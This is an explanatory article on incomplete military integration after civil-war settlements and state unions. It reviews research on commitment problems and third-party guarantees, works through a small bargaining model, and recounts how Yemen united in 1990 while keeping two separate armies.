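# Incomplete military integration after state unifications and peace settlements

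## What military integration is and how it can be left unfinished

Military integration means combining formerly rival forces into one army under one command. It is incomplete when a union or peace deal is formally in force but at least one side still keeps forces that obey its own leaders. For example, North Yemen and South Yemen united in May 1990 under one government and one constitution but kept separate armies.

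The definition depends on whom soldiers obey, because a soldier can wear the national uniform, draw national pay and appear on the defence ministry's rolls while still taking orders from a commander the ministry did not choose. "Chain of command" here means the line of officers whose orders a unit actually obeys, whatever its formal status.

Researchers often use a wider term, military power-sharing. In *Military Power-Sharing and Inclusion in Peace Processes*, Bell, Gluckstein and colleagues (2018) apply it to any agreement by which armed rivals share military decisions or tasks, or by which ethnic groups or former fighters get a proportionate place in the ranks or the command. Their definition also covers the police. Merging forces is one form of power-sharing, but other forms keep the forces separate. Rivals can sit together on a defence council or give each other a veto, as in Mozambique,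 where an order was valid only if two generals of equal rank, one from each side, had signed it. The state can also adopt a rebel force whole and call it a state force. A settlement can therefore include a lot of military power-sharing and very little military integration. Bell and colleagues remark that some of these arrangements split power more than they share it, and describe the result as "forces within forces".

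### Integration, disarmament and demobilisation

Peace agreements usually deal with fighters under the heading of disarmament, demobilisation and reintegration (DDR). Disarmament is the collection of weapons, and demobilisation is the release of fighters from an armed force. According to *Negotiating disarmament and demobilisation*, a review of how peace agreements treat the two, demobilisation can begin with anything from processing individuals in temporary centres to massing troops in camps, and it often continues with a package of support. It may also involve some disarmament. Reintegration is the return of fighters to civilian life. Military integration is nearly the opposite, because it keeps fighters as soldiers and changes the army.

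Most settlements integrate some fighters and demobilise others. In 2009 the parties in Burundi divided the members of the FNL, a rebel movement, into three groups: 3,500 would join the state's defence and security forces, 5,000 would demobilise, and up to 10,000 more would count as "associated adults" of the movement. All of them had to hand their weapons to an African Union force first. Handing in a weapon therefore does not show whether a fighter will join the new army or demobilise.

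The two processes also conflict. Demobilisation reduces the number of people under arms, as a poor country emerging from war usually needs to do, while integration adds former enemies to an army that the war has already enlarged. Negotiators look for ways around this. Djibouti's 2001 agreement, for example, offered former combatants either early retirement, with cash for the pension contributions they had missed, or civil service jobs.

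The Mozambican agreement of October 1992 is a good example of a complete merger on paper. The government and the rebel movement RENAMO would each contribute troops to a new national force, and the rest would disarm and go home. Under the agreement, no other force was to exist by the time of the elections.

### How deep a merger goes

An army can be more or less integrated. In *Misplaced Faith in Military Integration after Civil War* (2016), the political scientists Ronald Krebs and Roy Licklider compare eleven countries that attempted a merger after a civil war and describe the differences along three dimensions.

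One part of integration is the size and balance of the intake: how many soldiers come from each side, and whether one side greatly outnumbers the other. Negotiators often set these shares in numbers. RENAMO obtained half of the new Mozambican force at every level, including the navy, where it had never had a role. In Burundi in 2003, the transitional government took 60 percent of the places in the new force and the CNDD-FDD, a rebel movement, took 40 percent. Three years earlier, the Arusha agreement had barred any ethnic group from supplying more than half of Burundi's national force. The two rules cover different kinds of balance, since an army can be balanced between ethnic groups and still consist mostly of one faction's men.

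Krebs and Licklider call the mixing of soldiers within units horizontal integration. A horizontally integrated battalion draws its members from both sides according to skill and merit, rather than being one side's old battalion under a new name. Bosnia's army still organised its units by nationality at the time of their study. A battalion whose members all come from one side can change sides as a unit, with its officers and equipment, while a mixed battalion would have to split up first.

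Vertical integration, the mixing of the officer corps, concerns who holds the top commands. This is often the hardest part to negotiate, because guerrilla officers tend to have high ranks and little formal training. The Arusha agreement promised accelerated training for officers from the armed movements. In Angola in 2002, the rebel movement UNITA won the right to name which of its officers would enter the national army. In Mozambique, RENAMO's men kept their ranks even when they lacked the matching training. Even so, the Mozambican merger never met RENAMO's demands for ranking positions, according to a 2010 account by Regalia that Bell and colleagues quote.

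A merger can advance far on one of these dimensions and very little on another. An army may take in soldiers evenly from both sides but keep them in separate battalions, or it may mix the battalions but draw almost all of its general staff from the winning side.

The three dimensions describe an army's composition, but completeness, as used here, depends on whom its units obey. Segregated units make a divided chain of command more likely but don't prove that one exists. Bosnia's army was certainly shallow, but whether it was also incomplete depends on whose orders its units would have followed in a crisis, which no organisation chart can show. Conversely, an army can look well integrated in its numbers and ranks while a private network of officers operates beneath the formal structure.

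Researchers disagree about how much the depth of integration matters for peace. In a study of 77 post-conflict societies, Margit Bussmann found that war was more likely to return where rebel forces stayed separate. But in *United They Fall* (2016), Krebs and Licklider doubt that integration has much causal effect on peace.

### The forms that incompleteness takes

Mergers stop short in a handful of recognisable ways.

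- Two intact armies: each side keeps its whole force and its own commanders under a shared government.
- Exchanged garrisons: each side stations units in the other's territory as a sign of trust, and those units go on obeying their home command.
- Joint units beside parent armies: soldiers from both sides serve in a common formation while the armies they came from still exist.
- Bloc integration: a force enters the new army as whole units under its own officers.
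- A retained guard or militia: a side gives up most of its force and keeps an armed remnant, sometimes under a state label.

Real cases tend to combine them. Yemen had both two intact armies and exchanged garrisons. Sudan's Comprehensive Peace Agreement of 2005, between the government in Khartoum and the southern rebels of the Sudan People's Liberation Army (SPLA), left both armies standing and added Joint Integrated Units beside them. The agreement planned for 39,000 troops in five infantry divisions and an independent brigade, with the largest division, of 9,000, in Equatoria in the far south. It also assigned the joint units to help protect the oil installations. Yet the battalions inside these units still reflected the separate fighting forces, as Bell and colleagues note, so the mixing stopped well above the level of the ordinary soldier.

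Bloc integration is the form most easily mistaken for a finished merger, because on paper only one army is left. Its opposite is individual integration, in which fighters enter the new army one by one and the army spreads them across its units. The Democratic Republic of the Congo is the standard cautionary example. In 2009 its government made peace with the CNDP, an armed group in the east of the country, and agreed to recognise its members' ranks in the army and the police. Eriksson Baaz and Verweijen write in *The M23 rebellion and the dead-end street of military integration* that under such deals the army let groups that had joined it stay in their old strongholds, with unchecked control over lucrative areas. They add that the groups' networks survived as parallel command structures inside the army. By the definition above, the merger was incomplete, although all those fighters were formally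 government soldiers.

A single agreement can prescribe more than one of these routes. Mali's 1992 National Pact with the northern rebel movements called for fighters to join the state's uniformed services "individually, voluntarily and based on criteria of competence". The same article created special one-year army units that would consist mainly of the movements' combatants.

As the Malian time limit shows, arrangements also differ in whether the parties meant them to last, which the list of forms leaves out. Some settlements keep forces separate temporarily and set a date for merging them. Others make the separation part of a permanent bargain. In still others, the parties agree to a full merger and then do not carry it out. The situation on the ground may look the same in all three cases, even though the armies' leaders expect quite different things of the coming year.

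### Unions of states and settlements inside one state

Yemen was a union of two states. Burundi, Mozambique, Congo and Mali were settlements inside one, and the differences are real.

When two states unite, both armies are lawful, and each has a ministry, a budget, a pay scale and an officer corps with recognized ranks. The difficulty is that posts are duplicated, so two chiefs of staff may have a claim to one position. When a government settles with rebels, the rebel force starts with no legal standing, and much of the negotiation goes into giving it some. The agreements that Bell and colleagues collected contain many amnesties, committees on the recognition of ranks, and rules about who counts as a combatant. Small legal details can cause lasting grievances. RENAMO's veterans, for example, did not qualify for the pensions that government veterans received, because the scheme was based on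 deductions from government salaries, which guerrillas had never been paid.

The parties to a settlement don't have to be a government and its rebels. The Juba agreement of 2006 provided for the SPLA to absorb the South Sudan Defense Forces, a southern force that had fought the SPLA as an ally of Khartoum, according to Good Authority's *Uniting warring armies after a civil war sounds like a good idea* (2016).

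The military question is nevertheless the same in all these cases. Once a union takes effect, the two armies are inside a single state, and if they fight each other the result is a civil war. The side that dissolves its army first also loses its means of making the other keep the rest of the agreement. Glassmyer and Sambanis (2008) make this point about rebels in *Rebel—Military Integration and Civil War Termination*: once rebels demobilise, they lose bargaining power, and the government can go back on its promises. The same reasoning applies to the smaller state in a union. A former state also has a capital, ministries and a remembered border to fall back on if the union fails, which probably makes secession easier to attempt.

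Krebs and Licklider's eleven cases and Bussmann's 77 societies all come from the aftermath of civil wars, so applying these studies' findings to a union like Yemen's means arguing by analogy. The analogy seems good, for the reason just given, but nobody has tested it on a large set of unions.

### How common such plans are

Civil war settlements often include plans to merge the opposing armies. The political scientist Caroline Hartzell found that nearly 40 percent of the settlements of 128 civil wars from 1945 to 2006 called for some integration of forces. (Krebs and Licklider, who popularised the figure, sometimes give the 128 as wars and sometimes as settlements. If each war had one settlement, about fifty called for integration.) In *Mixed Motives*, Hartzell (2014) treats the practice as growing and tests several explanations for the growth.

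Newer counts measure related but different things. Bell and colleagues found 193 provisions for military power-sharing across 1,518 peace agreements signed between 1990 and 2015, or roughly one for every eight agreements, a much lower rate than Hartzell's. The two figures are compatible because the 1,518 agreements include ceasefires, preliminary deals and renewals, most of which would never have dealt with the shape of the future army, and the 193 provisions include joint ceasefire commissions that merged no forces. Sub-Saharan Africa accounts for 59 percent of the cases. Over those years the number of provisions rose and fell with the number of agreements and showed no separate trend, so any growth of the kind Hartzell describes may have happened mostly in the decades before 1990.

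The most recent dataset covers DDR. Palik, Rivera Celestino and colleagues (2025) report in *Disarmament, demobilization, and reintegration in peace agreements (1975–2021)* that 47 percent of peace agreements in that period had at least one of the three components and 26.9 percent had all three. *Costly Concessions*, a related article, examines in detail the 78 full packages in a set of 292 agreements. These figures cannot be used to update Hartzell's, because a government and a rebel movement can agree to every element of DDR without merging any of their forces.

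These statistical studies all count agreements to integrate rather than what the parties then did, as Licklider himself complains in Sustainable Security's *The Missing Link(s) Between Military Integration and Civil War Resumption* (2017). There is little evidence on what they did. Bell and colleagues cite a 2008 finding by Jarstad and Nilsson that parties fully implemented only about a third of military power-sharing provisions. In 2016, Krebs and Licklider still saw no systematic evidence across countries on how mergers were carried out, though many specialists on particular countries had told them that parties often commit to integration and then fail to deliver it. If the one-third figure is roughly right, most promised mergers are left unfinished.

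## Why parties agree to unite but keep their armies

Leaders who promise to merge their armies can have good reason to keep them even when both sides want peace and understand each other perfectly, though some may be acting in bad faith. Political scientists explain that reason as a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side will later be able to gain by breaking it. An army matters more here than any other asset because a party without one keeps its ministries, revenue share and reserved seats only as long as its former enemy chooses to respect them.

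### The commitment problem

The idea comes from research on wars between states. War destroys lives and property, so some division of the disputed goods should leave both sides better off than fighting over them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why rational leaders fail to agree on one. He answers that leaders hide or exaggerate their strength, and that they sometimes cannot trust each other to uphold a deal even when nobody is hiding anything. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather they both live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings don't help, because the victim of a betrayal is dead and cannot retaliate.

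The same difficulty arises when one side is about to grow stronger. It may sincerely promise to keep its demands modest, but both sides know it will be able to demand more once it is stronger. Fearon stresses that the declining side goes to war because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power cause several kinds of war, including wars over territory that is itself a source of military strength. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, and according to Fearon a main reason was that the Finns expected Stalin to use the islands to press them for more. A party that hands over its army makes the same kind of concession on a much larger scale.

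Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, applies this reasoning to civil wars. After a war between states, each army can withdraw behind its own border and rearm, but the parties to a civil war must eventually dissolve their separate forces, and for a time they can neither enforce the treaty nor survive an attack. In a companion paper, *Designing Transitions from Violent Civil War* (1997), Walter distinguishes two dangers. The other side may attack by surprise during demobilisation, or it may wait until integration is complete and then shut its partner out of government. A party that keeps its army has some protection against both.

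Robert Mugabe, who led one of the guerrilla movements in Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), valued control of the army above seats in parliament. In a 1977 interview that Walter quotes, he said he would rather have the guerrillas control the army while Ian Smith, the white prime minister, held every seat than win a parliamentary majority and leave Smith in control of the army.

### A worked example

A small model shows how much strength a side can safely give up. It combines Fearon's bargaining assumptions with Powell's measure of the cost of war.

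Two sides share a state whose revenue and offices, the "prize", are worth 1 a year. Each side values next year's prize at D times this year's, where D, the discount factor, is below 1. The winner of a war takes the whole prize from then on, but the fighting destroys a share d of it. One side has a chance p of winning if it fights now and a chance q if it disarms first and has to fight next year.

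Fighting now is worth p(1−d)/(1−D) to that side, where dividing by 1−D adds up all the future years. Peace is worth at most 1 + Dq(1−d)/(1−D). The 1 is the entire prize for the current year, which is the most the other side could possibly hand over. The remainder is what the disarmed side can expect from next year onward, when its stronger rival will offer just enough to keep it from fighting. The side therefore fights now if

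p(1−d)/(1−D) > 1 + Dq(1−d)/(1−D).

Suppose p = 0.5, d = 0.2 and D = 0.9. War is worth 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.1 = 4.0. If disarming would cut the side's chance of winning to 0.2, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.1 = 2.44, so the side fights. If it keeps its army and its chance stays at 0.5, peace is worth up to 4.6, and it can accept a union. The break-even value of this chance, q, is about 0.42.

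While the two armies are equal, each side can insist on at least 40 percent of the prize each year, so both prefer any lasting split between 40–60 and 60–40 to war. Once one side has disarmed to q = 0.2, its rival can reduce the disarmed side's share to 16 percent a year, and even receiving the whole prize for one year would not make up for the loss.

The assumption that the stronger side takes all it can is harsh. Powell's general condition for war is harder to meet, because it assumes that the stronger side offers the most it could credibly promise, which is everything beyond what it could win by fighting. The table gives the value of peace under both assumptions, for comparison with the value of war, which is 4.0.

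| Chance of winning next year (q) | Peace at most, if the stronger side drives a hard bargain | Peace at most, if it concedes all it credibly can |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (army kept) | 4.60 | 6.40 |
| 0.4 | 3.88 | 5.68 |
| 0.3 | 3.16 | 4.96 |
| 0.2 | 2.44 | 4.24 |
| 0.1 | 1.72 | 3.52 |

The columns differ by 1.8, the present value of what the two sides save by not fighting from next year on. Under the generous assumption, the break-even point falls to about 0.17, so a side could disarm to 0.2 without preferring war, but at 0.1 it fights under either assumption. A moderate loss of strength therefore prevents disarmament only if a side expects its partner to be greedy, while a nearly total loss prevents it whatever the side expects. A party that dissolves its whole army while the other army stays intact is probably near the bottom of the table.

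Some statistical evidence supports the premise that concessions depend on threats. *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* treats a government's choice to share power with an ethnic group as depending on how dangerous the group is and whether the government can offer credible guarantees. Using worldwide data on ethnic groups, the study finds strong evidence that governments make this choice strategically. A group that disarms gives its government less reason to keep sharing power.

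The stronger side may also want the weaker one to stay armed. Fearon points out that a rising power can gain by limiting its new strength or transferring some of it, because it then avoids a preventive attack. In a union, the simplest way to do this is to let the partner keep its army. Separate armies can therefore be part of the original bargain, as in the Yemeni union of 1990, and do not necessarily show that either side has cheated.

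### Why the parties cannot simply disarm together

If both armies shrank at the same pace, each side's chance of winning would stay at 0.5 and, in theory, neither would lose anything. Walter gives several reasons why the parties rarely manage this alone. They can postpone disarmament or do it in reciprocal steps, but any real merger eventually leaves each side unable to defend itself, and an opponent only has to wait until then to attack. A disarmament plan that is 95 percent safe may look good to a mediator, but for the parties the other 5 percent can mean annihilation. The new ministries and courts that should protect everyone do little to reassure them, because these institutions are untested and their first staff are the former combatants' own officials.

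The model gives some support to moving slowly. Suppose a side's chance of winning falls by 0.05 a year, from 0.5 to 0.2 over six years. Even against a hard bargainer, that side never gains by fighting at any single step, although the same fall in one year would mean war. The risk of war therefore depends on the size of the largest step. Powell makes the same point about territory: a series of small concessions can be peaceful until one of them includes a mountain pass or a river line that sharply changes the odds. The military equivalent might be giving up a side's last armoured brigade or its only air base.

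### How the case for war can return

In the model, keeping an army preserves peace only while that army keeps its relative strength. Suppose a side enters a union with its forces intact and a 0.5 chance of winning a war, then learns that its chance will drop to 0.3 next year. Its partner may have found new revenue, bought aircraft or begun to recruit its officers. If the partner bargains hard, peace is now worth at most 3.16 to the weakening side, while war is worth 4.0. That side has the same reason to fight as one that is about to disarm, even though it has given up none of its forces.

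If the drop is still two years away, the side can wait, because a year of peace followed by a war at full strength is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4.0 = 4.6. It gains by attacking only in the final year before the drop. That year is a defection window, a period in a merger when one side could gain by attacking or breaking its promises. A union can be calm for years and then become dangerous without any change in what its leaders want. A fixed date for completing the merger can create such a window, since both sides know in advance when the balance will change.

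Separate armies also make a surprise attack possible. In Powell's version of the gunslingers' problem, if fighting destroys a fifth of the prize (d = 0.2), no division of it is safe when striking first instead of being struck raises a side's chance of winning by more than 0.25. For example, if each side has a 0.65 chance of winning when it attacks and a 0.35 chance when it is attacked, each needs 52 percent of the prize to refrain from attacking, and the two shares add up to more than the whole. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large. He thinks they usually narrow the range of workable deals and so make other disputes harder to settle.

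### Outside guarantees and Walter's evidence

A third-party guarantee is an outside power's promise to monitor or enforce a settlement. In the model, a guarantor helps by keeping a disarmed side's prospects above the break-even point. In the example, protection equivalent to a q of 0.42 would be enough even against a hard bargainer, so the guarantor does not have to restore full equality.

If disarmament is the obstacle, wars between states should end in negotiation more often than civil wars, because states keep their armies afterwards. Walter finds that between 1940 and 1990, 55 percent of interstate wars ended in a negotiated settlement, but only 20 percent of civil wars did. The 41 civil wars she studies each caused at least 1,000 battle deaths a year and involved the national government, and both sides resisted effectively. She counts a settlement as successful if the combatants drafted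 it through real bargaining, it left the opposition intact as a bargaining party, and the war did not resume for at least five years. If a treaty collapsed sooner, she records the eventual military result.

Walter defines a guarantee as any promise, explicit or implied, to protect the parties while they carry out the treaty. A public promise to intervene counts as a weak guarantee, a deployment of at least 500 soldiers as a moderate one, and a deployment of at least 10,000 as a strong one. All six wars with a guarantee ended in a successful settlement, compared with two of the 35 wars without one.

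That comparison somewhat overstates the effect of guarantees, because there were no serious negotiations in most of the 35 wars. Among the 17 wars with serious talks, the talks succeeded in all six with a guarantee and in two of the eleven without one. Military stalemate was the only other factor that helped predict success in this smaller group. Neither the ethnic or religious character of a war nor the presence of a mediator made a significant difference.

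Outsiders may give guarantees only to settlements that would have succeeded anyway. To address this possibility, Walter looks at agreements that had already resolved the main political issues. Uganda's accord of December 1985 divided the posts on the military council and provided for a new army, but Britain and Canada declined to join the peacekeeping force and the parties never carried out the terms. In Chad, the parties set up a unity government in 1979, but the promised African force did not arrive on schedule and the government broke down within months.

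The two successes without a guarantee were Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. The Yemeni settlement ended a civil war in the North, twenty years before the union with the South. The rival parties in both countries lacked organised armies of their own. Small bands of armed peasants had done much of the fighting in Colombia, and Yemen's royalists had to negotiate with tribal sheikhs before every large operation. The settling parties could buy the loyalty of generals or tribes instead of merging two hostile forces, so they never went through a dangerous period of disarmament.

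Walter also finds that outside guarantees and internal safeguards partly substitute for each other. The weakest guarantee in her data was the Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie's personal promise to Sudan's southern rebels in 1972. That settlement included unusually detailed protections, among them an army command in the south divided equally between northerners and southerners. Lebanon's 1958 settlement contained little beyond a coalition cabinet, but about 14,000 American troops backed it. Other settlements left the parties with some armed forces of their own. Under the Zimbabwean agreement of 1979, the white minority kept control of the air force, and many guerrillas assembled near the borders, where they could escape if the other side attacked. Nicaragua's Contra rebels obtained the right to police 23 zones, which covered about a fifth of the country.

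In most of the cases in Walter's study, demands to disarm made the parties more afraid of attack. The parties assumed that the enemy could hide weapons or buy new ones, and they felt safer when each side kept weapons that the other could see. This is the study's most direct evidence that incomplete integration can reassure the parties, at least during the transition.

But a guarantee must be believable. Walter thinks the outside power needs its own interest in the settlement, enough force to punish either side, and a visible sign of resolve, such as troops stationed at assembly areas. It doesn't have to be neutral, but it must stay until the new government and army exist, because a known departure date only postpones the drop in the weaker side's prospects. Foreign forces withdrew after the agreements in Laos and Vietnam in the 1970s, and both wars resumed.

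### Whether a guarantee is necessary

The record of six successes in six cases is weaker than it looks. Walter counts very large foreign deployments as guarantees if they brought peace, so her definition of a strong guarantee partly depends on the outcome. Both wars in that category were Lebanese, and her companion paper's stricter list omits them because too few people died, which leaves four cases. She also treats guarantees that lapsed or never arrived, as in Laos, Vietnam and Chad, as no guarantee, which has a similar effect. This is a defensible way to test whether protection works when it is present, but it is less informative about how often protection promised at signing is delivered.

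The stricter list covers 29 wars between 1940 and 1992. The parties held serious talks in 17 of them and signed a political settlement in 13. Eight of the settlements lasted. In the other five wars the parties went back to fighting, which fits Walter's view that carrying out a deal is a separate problem from reaching one.

Peceny and Stanley (2001) argue in *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* that outsiders can end civil wars without forceful guarantees or other coercion. They can do so by promoting liberal democracy, which changes the combatants' institutions and even their identities. Peceny and Stanley disagree with Walter partly about what small missions do. Walter codes Nicaragua as a moderate guarantee because of the 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers and 800 Venezuelan paratroopers sent there. She acknowledges that a force of that class could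 not stop a determined attack, but treats it as a deterrent because it signals commitment. The same facts are compatible with Peceny and Stanley's view that other kinds of outside help ended the war.

Their objection also concerns the model's assumption that each side's power changes but its aims do not. If a settlement turns rebels into politicians who need votes, the stronger side may no longer want to use its advantage, and a low q becomes less frightening. This seems plausible for some countries, but it helps less at the moment of disarmament, when a party would have to stake its survival on new habits and institutions that barely exist.

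In Monica Toft's data for 1940 to 2000, published in *Ending Civil Wars* (2010), settlements account for 19 percent of civil war endings, close to Walter's 20 percent. But two-thirds of those settlements came in the 1990s, when they ended 41 percent of the civil wars that finished, so Walter's figure describes the Cold War decades and should not be used as a general rate. Toft's definition of a settlement allows for a third party but does not require one. She also finds that war returns more often after settlements than after victories, and she blames the design of recent agreements, which reward cooperation but do too little to threaten those who break their word. Like Walter, she thinks promises need some force behind them, but her argument leaves more room for that force to come from inside the country, possibly from a party's own surviving army.

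### Allies and officers

A leader may keep an army to guard against people on the same side as well as the former enemy. Powell analyses a state with two factions, in which the ruling faction has to give the other a minimum share of the spoils to prevent a coup or a civil war. If victory abroad would make the ruling faction more likely to stay in power, it may choose war even though the state as a whole would do better at peace, because it prefers a larger share of a smaller total.

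Powell writes about the decision to fight, but the same reasoning applies to the decision to merge armies. A leader who dissolves an army becomes vulnerable to rivals within the movement as well as to the old enemy. The SPLA in southern Sudan, for example, faced other armed southerners as well as the government in Khartoum, and would have needed troops even if it had fully trusted Khartoum. An outside guarantee of the settlement between the two main parties would not remove this motive, because it would not protect leaders from rivals on their own side.

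Officers also have a personal interest in keeping their armies separate, because a merger creates duplicate posts and threatens their salaries, ranks, housing and, often, their part in local business. The settlements in Colombia and North Yemen worked partly because commanders and tribes would change their allegiance for payment. In Congo, Eriksson Baaz and Verweijen found that armed groups that had nominally joined the army held on to the profitable areas they controlled. This evidence is indirect and doesn't measure how much officers' incomes delay mergers in general.

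The remedies differ as well. Peacekeepers can reassure a frightened party, but they offer nothing to a colonel who will lose a command. A pension or an equivalent post might persuade the colonel to accept the merger. Officers who fear for their positions also have little need to reject a merger openly. They usually control personnel lists, weapons inventories and troop movements, so they can delay the merger while their political leaders continue to endorse it.

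## How Yemen united in 1990 with two armies

Until 1990 Yemen was two states. President Ali Abdullah Salih, a career soldier, ruled the north from Sana'a through the army and a wide network of patronage. The south, with its capital at Aden, was a Marxist state under the Yemen Socialist Party (YSP), led by Ali Salim al-Baid. The two countries fought border wars in 1972 and 1979. After the first war they signed agreements to unite, which many observers saw more as a way to end the fighting than as a plan for union.

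### Why both leaderships wanted union quickly

Whitaker, in *The Birth of Modern Yemen*, traces the successful unification attempt to a dispute over oil. Both states were exploring for oil near an unmarked stretch of border, and by March 1988 both had massed tanks there. Salih and al-Baid met in April, and by early May they had agreed to demilitarise 2,200 square kilometres, develop the area jointly and let citizens cross the border with an identity card. The open border had the largest effect. Southerners found well-stocked shops in the north, and many stayed. Southern leaders estimated that the south lost 250,000 people in two years, almost a tenth of its population.

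Northern leaders saw that the south was weak and thought they might not get another chance to unite for years, so they were willing to make large concessions. The YSP had more pressing reasons to unite but was more reluctant. It was losing its Soviet and East German aid, and Marxist governments elsewhere were collapsing. But the south had less than a fifth of the combined population, and the party feared that the north would absorb it. For most of 1989 it therefore argued for uniting slowly. Jarallah Umar, one of its leading thinkers, proposed four or five years of joint projects before full integration, and in November al-Baid called for a transitional federation.

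Salih arrived in Aden at the end of that month with documents for a federation of this kind, which would have merged the two states' foreign and defence ministries but kept their local governments and ruling parties. Al-Baid astonished the northern delegation by rejecting it and proposing full union. Whitaker points out that a federation would have required the south to give up its own defence ministry almost immediately, while full union, though more ambitious, required nothing irrevocable for about a year. Al-Baid's colleagues disagree about his motives, so this may not have been his reasoning. Whatever his reasons, his plan left the merger of the armies until later.

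In early April 1990 the party's Politburo blocked al-Baid's attempt to become head of state, and disputes spread into the southern army. A former planning minister, Abd al-Qadir Bagammal, told Whitaker that the leaders, who came from Hadramaut in the east, could not be sure of the military because 70 percent of the soldiers came from Lahij in the west. Opponents of union were also campaigning in both states. Salih and al-Baid decided that a long delay was riskier than uniting quickly. In early May they set the union for 26 May, but they declared it on 22 May.

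### What the agreements settled and what they left open

Under the November 1989 plan, the two states would hold a referendum on a constitution and elect a joint parliament before uniting. The Sana'a Accord of 22 April 1990 reversed this order. The two states agreed on "total unity and amalgamation" under "single legislative, administrative and judicial authorities", according to the translation in al-bab's *Unification of Yemen* (1990). The union would take effect once both parliaments had ratified the accord and the draft constitution. The new state would then hold the referendum and the elections during a transition of two years and six months. None of the accord's ten articles mentions the armies.

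Joint committees hurriedly worked out the practical matters. Whitaker observes that their most detailed agreements covered the least contentious subjects. Both currencies became legal tender throughout the country, at 26 northern riyals to one southern dinar. Most of Aden's civil servants would move to Sana'a under a common salary framework, and nobody would lose a job. The committees even specified that officials should seal the south's secret archives with red wax.

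The two leaders addressed the armies only in a statement that Sana'a radio broadcast on 12 May. They declared that "the higher national interest requires" troops to leave Sana'a and Aden for areas that the military staff would choose. Whitaker notes that this wording describes a withdrawal as desirable without committing anyone to it. The statement gave no date for the withdrawal, and the leaders had no mechanism or timetable for merging the two forces. According to MERIP, a research group on the Middle East, they left that question to be resolved "through the democratic process".

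The negotiators set no timetable for fully integrating the armies, the currency or the civil service. The separate armies were more dangerous than the separate currencies because either army could overthrow the government, while two currencies could circulate for years without much harm.

The new constitution did little to clarify who commanded the armed forces. The old northern constitution had made the chairman of the presidency commander-in-chief. The new one dropped that clause and said only that the chairman of the five-member Presidential Council would head a National Defence Council. In practice, Whitaker writes, the YSP controlled the southern forces and Salih controlled the northern ones, mainly by placing relatives in key positions. During the later crisis, an Aden weekly printed the names of the 33 top northern officers, all from Salih's own Sinhan tribe. A newspaper loyal to Salih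 replied with a list of 55 southern officers from just two areas, Radfan and Dala'. The united state's defence minister was a socialist, but his appointment did not give the YSP authority over Salih's relatives.

### How the two sides shared power

The transitional parliament had 301 seats. All 159 members of the northern parliament and all 111 members of the southern one kept their seats, and the Presidential Council appointed another 31 members, mostly from southern groups that the YSP had excluded. Northerners made up about four-fifths of the population, but members of the old southern parliament held 37 percent of the seats.

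The YSP did even better in the executive. Salih's party, the General People's Congress (GPC), held three places on the Presidential Council and the YSP held two. Salih became president and al-Baid vice-president, a post the constitution did not mention. The YSP took half of the 34 cabinet seats, including defence and petroleum. The former southern president, Haidar abu-Bakr al-Attas, became prime minister.

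In Whitaker's view, the GPC was willing to be this generous because it knew that the arrangement would probably end with the first election. The YSP knew this too. It had 30 months to win votes in the north, merge with the GPC or accept being a permanent minority. It could lose seats and ministries in an election, but it would still have its army.

### The exchanged garrisons

The two sides exchanged garrisons at the time of the union, a step that Whitaker describes as a prelude to merging the armies. The YSP had five brigades in the north:

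- the Third Armoured at Amran, 38 miles from Sana'a;
- the Basahib at Dhamar, on the main road between Sana'a and Aden;
- the First Artillery at Yarim;
- the Fourth Infantry at Kawlan;
- the Fifth Infantry at Harf Sufyan.

The north placed the Amaliqa ("Giants") Brigade in Abyan, east of Aden, and the Second Armoured Brigade in Lahij. It also had a force near Aden airport from Central Security, which one of Salih's brothers headed.

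Abyan was especially valuable. The old border ran little more than 40 miles from the coast there, and the main road east passed through a narrow gap between the mountains and the sea. A force that held the province could cut Aden off from the oilfields of Hadramaut. Whitaker doubts later claims that Salih had planned from the start to control the south by force and that the YSP had naively sent its best troops into a trap. Any competent planner would have wanted troops in Abyan, and the brigade's supply route from the north was exposed. The southern troops were also sensibly placed, because Amran was close to Sana'a but lay in the territory of the Bakil, a tribal confederation with little liking for Salih's.

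The exchange of brigades was risky for both sides, because each brigade could threaten its hosts but also be surrounded by them. The war of 1994 began around these brigades' camps. The exchange also left the two armies under separate commands. Every unit kept its officers, equipment and loyalties, so the armies could merge only if the two leaderships later agreed to it.

### Merger plans that failed, 1990 to 1993

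The first attempt to agree on merging the armies failed within a month of the union, when the northern military rejected the defence minister's plan. The two sides also quarrelled over 164 pieces of weaponry, including tanks, that the southern state had ordered before the union. Whitaker reports that al-Baid insisted that the weapons be delivered to Aden.

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states expelled hundreds of thousands of Yemeni workers. The emergency brought Yemen's leaders together for what one northern leader called "about one year of cohesion". During that time, parliament passed laws on the press, investment and political parties, but the two armies remained separate.

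Some units had left Sana'a and Aden around the time of the union, but they returned in later crises. The YSP accused the GPC of breaking its word. The GPC suspected that the YSP wanted the soldiers out so that it could start riots more easily, and took that possibility seriously after riots in five northern cities in December 1992. Yemen had fewer than one police station per 100,000 people and relied on soldiers to keep order, so a withdrawal from the cities would probably not have lasted even if both parties had been sincere.

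The two sides disagreed more deeply over political influence in the ranks. A 1991 law barred members of the armed forces from belonging to a political party. The GPC wanted to enforce it, which in practice meant making southern officers give up their YSP membership. The YSP replied that family and tribal ties were equally partisan, and demanded that Salih remove his relatives and fellow tribesmen from senior commands. Each demand was reasonable by itself, but would have broken up the other side's system of control while leaving the proposer's own intact.

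Salih seems to have preferred to avoid the question by merging the two parties, which would have put both armies under one political leadership. According to MERIP, he was happy to merge the armies under his relatives' command, while southern leaders asked for reorganisation and appointment by merit. Meanwhile the two sides competed to promote their own men, and some northern tribesmen with almost no military knowledge received senior posts.

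The parties also failed to merge their secret services. In May 1992 they agreed to combine them under the joint supervision of a GPC interior minister and a YSP defence minister. The interior minister doubted that the plan would work, and the parties soon dropped it. The YSP complained that the supposedly new service was the old northern one with a few powerless southerners added, and it revived its own service.

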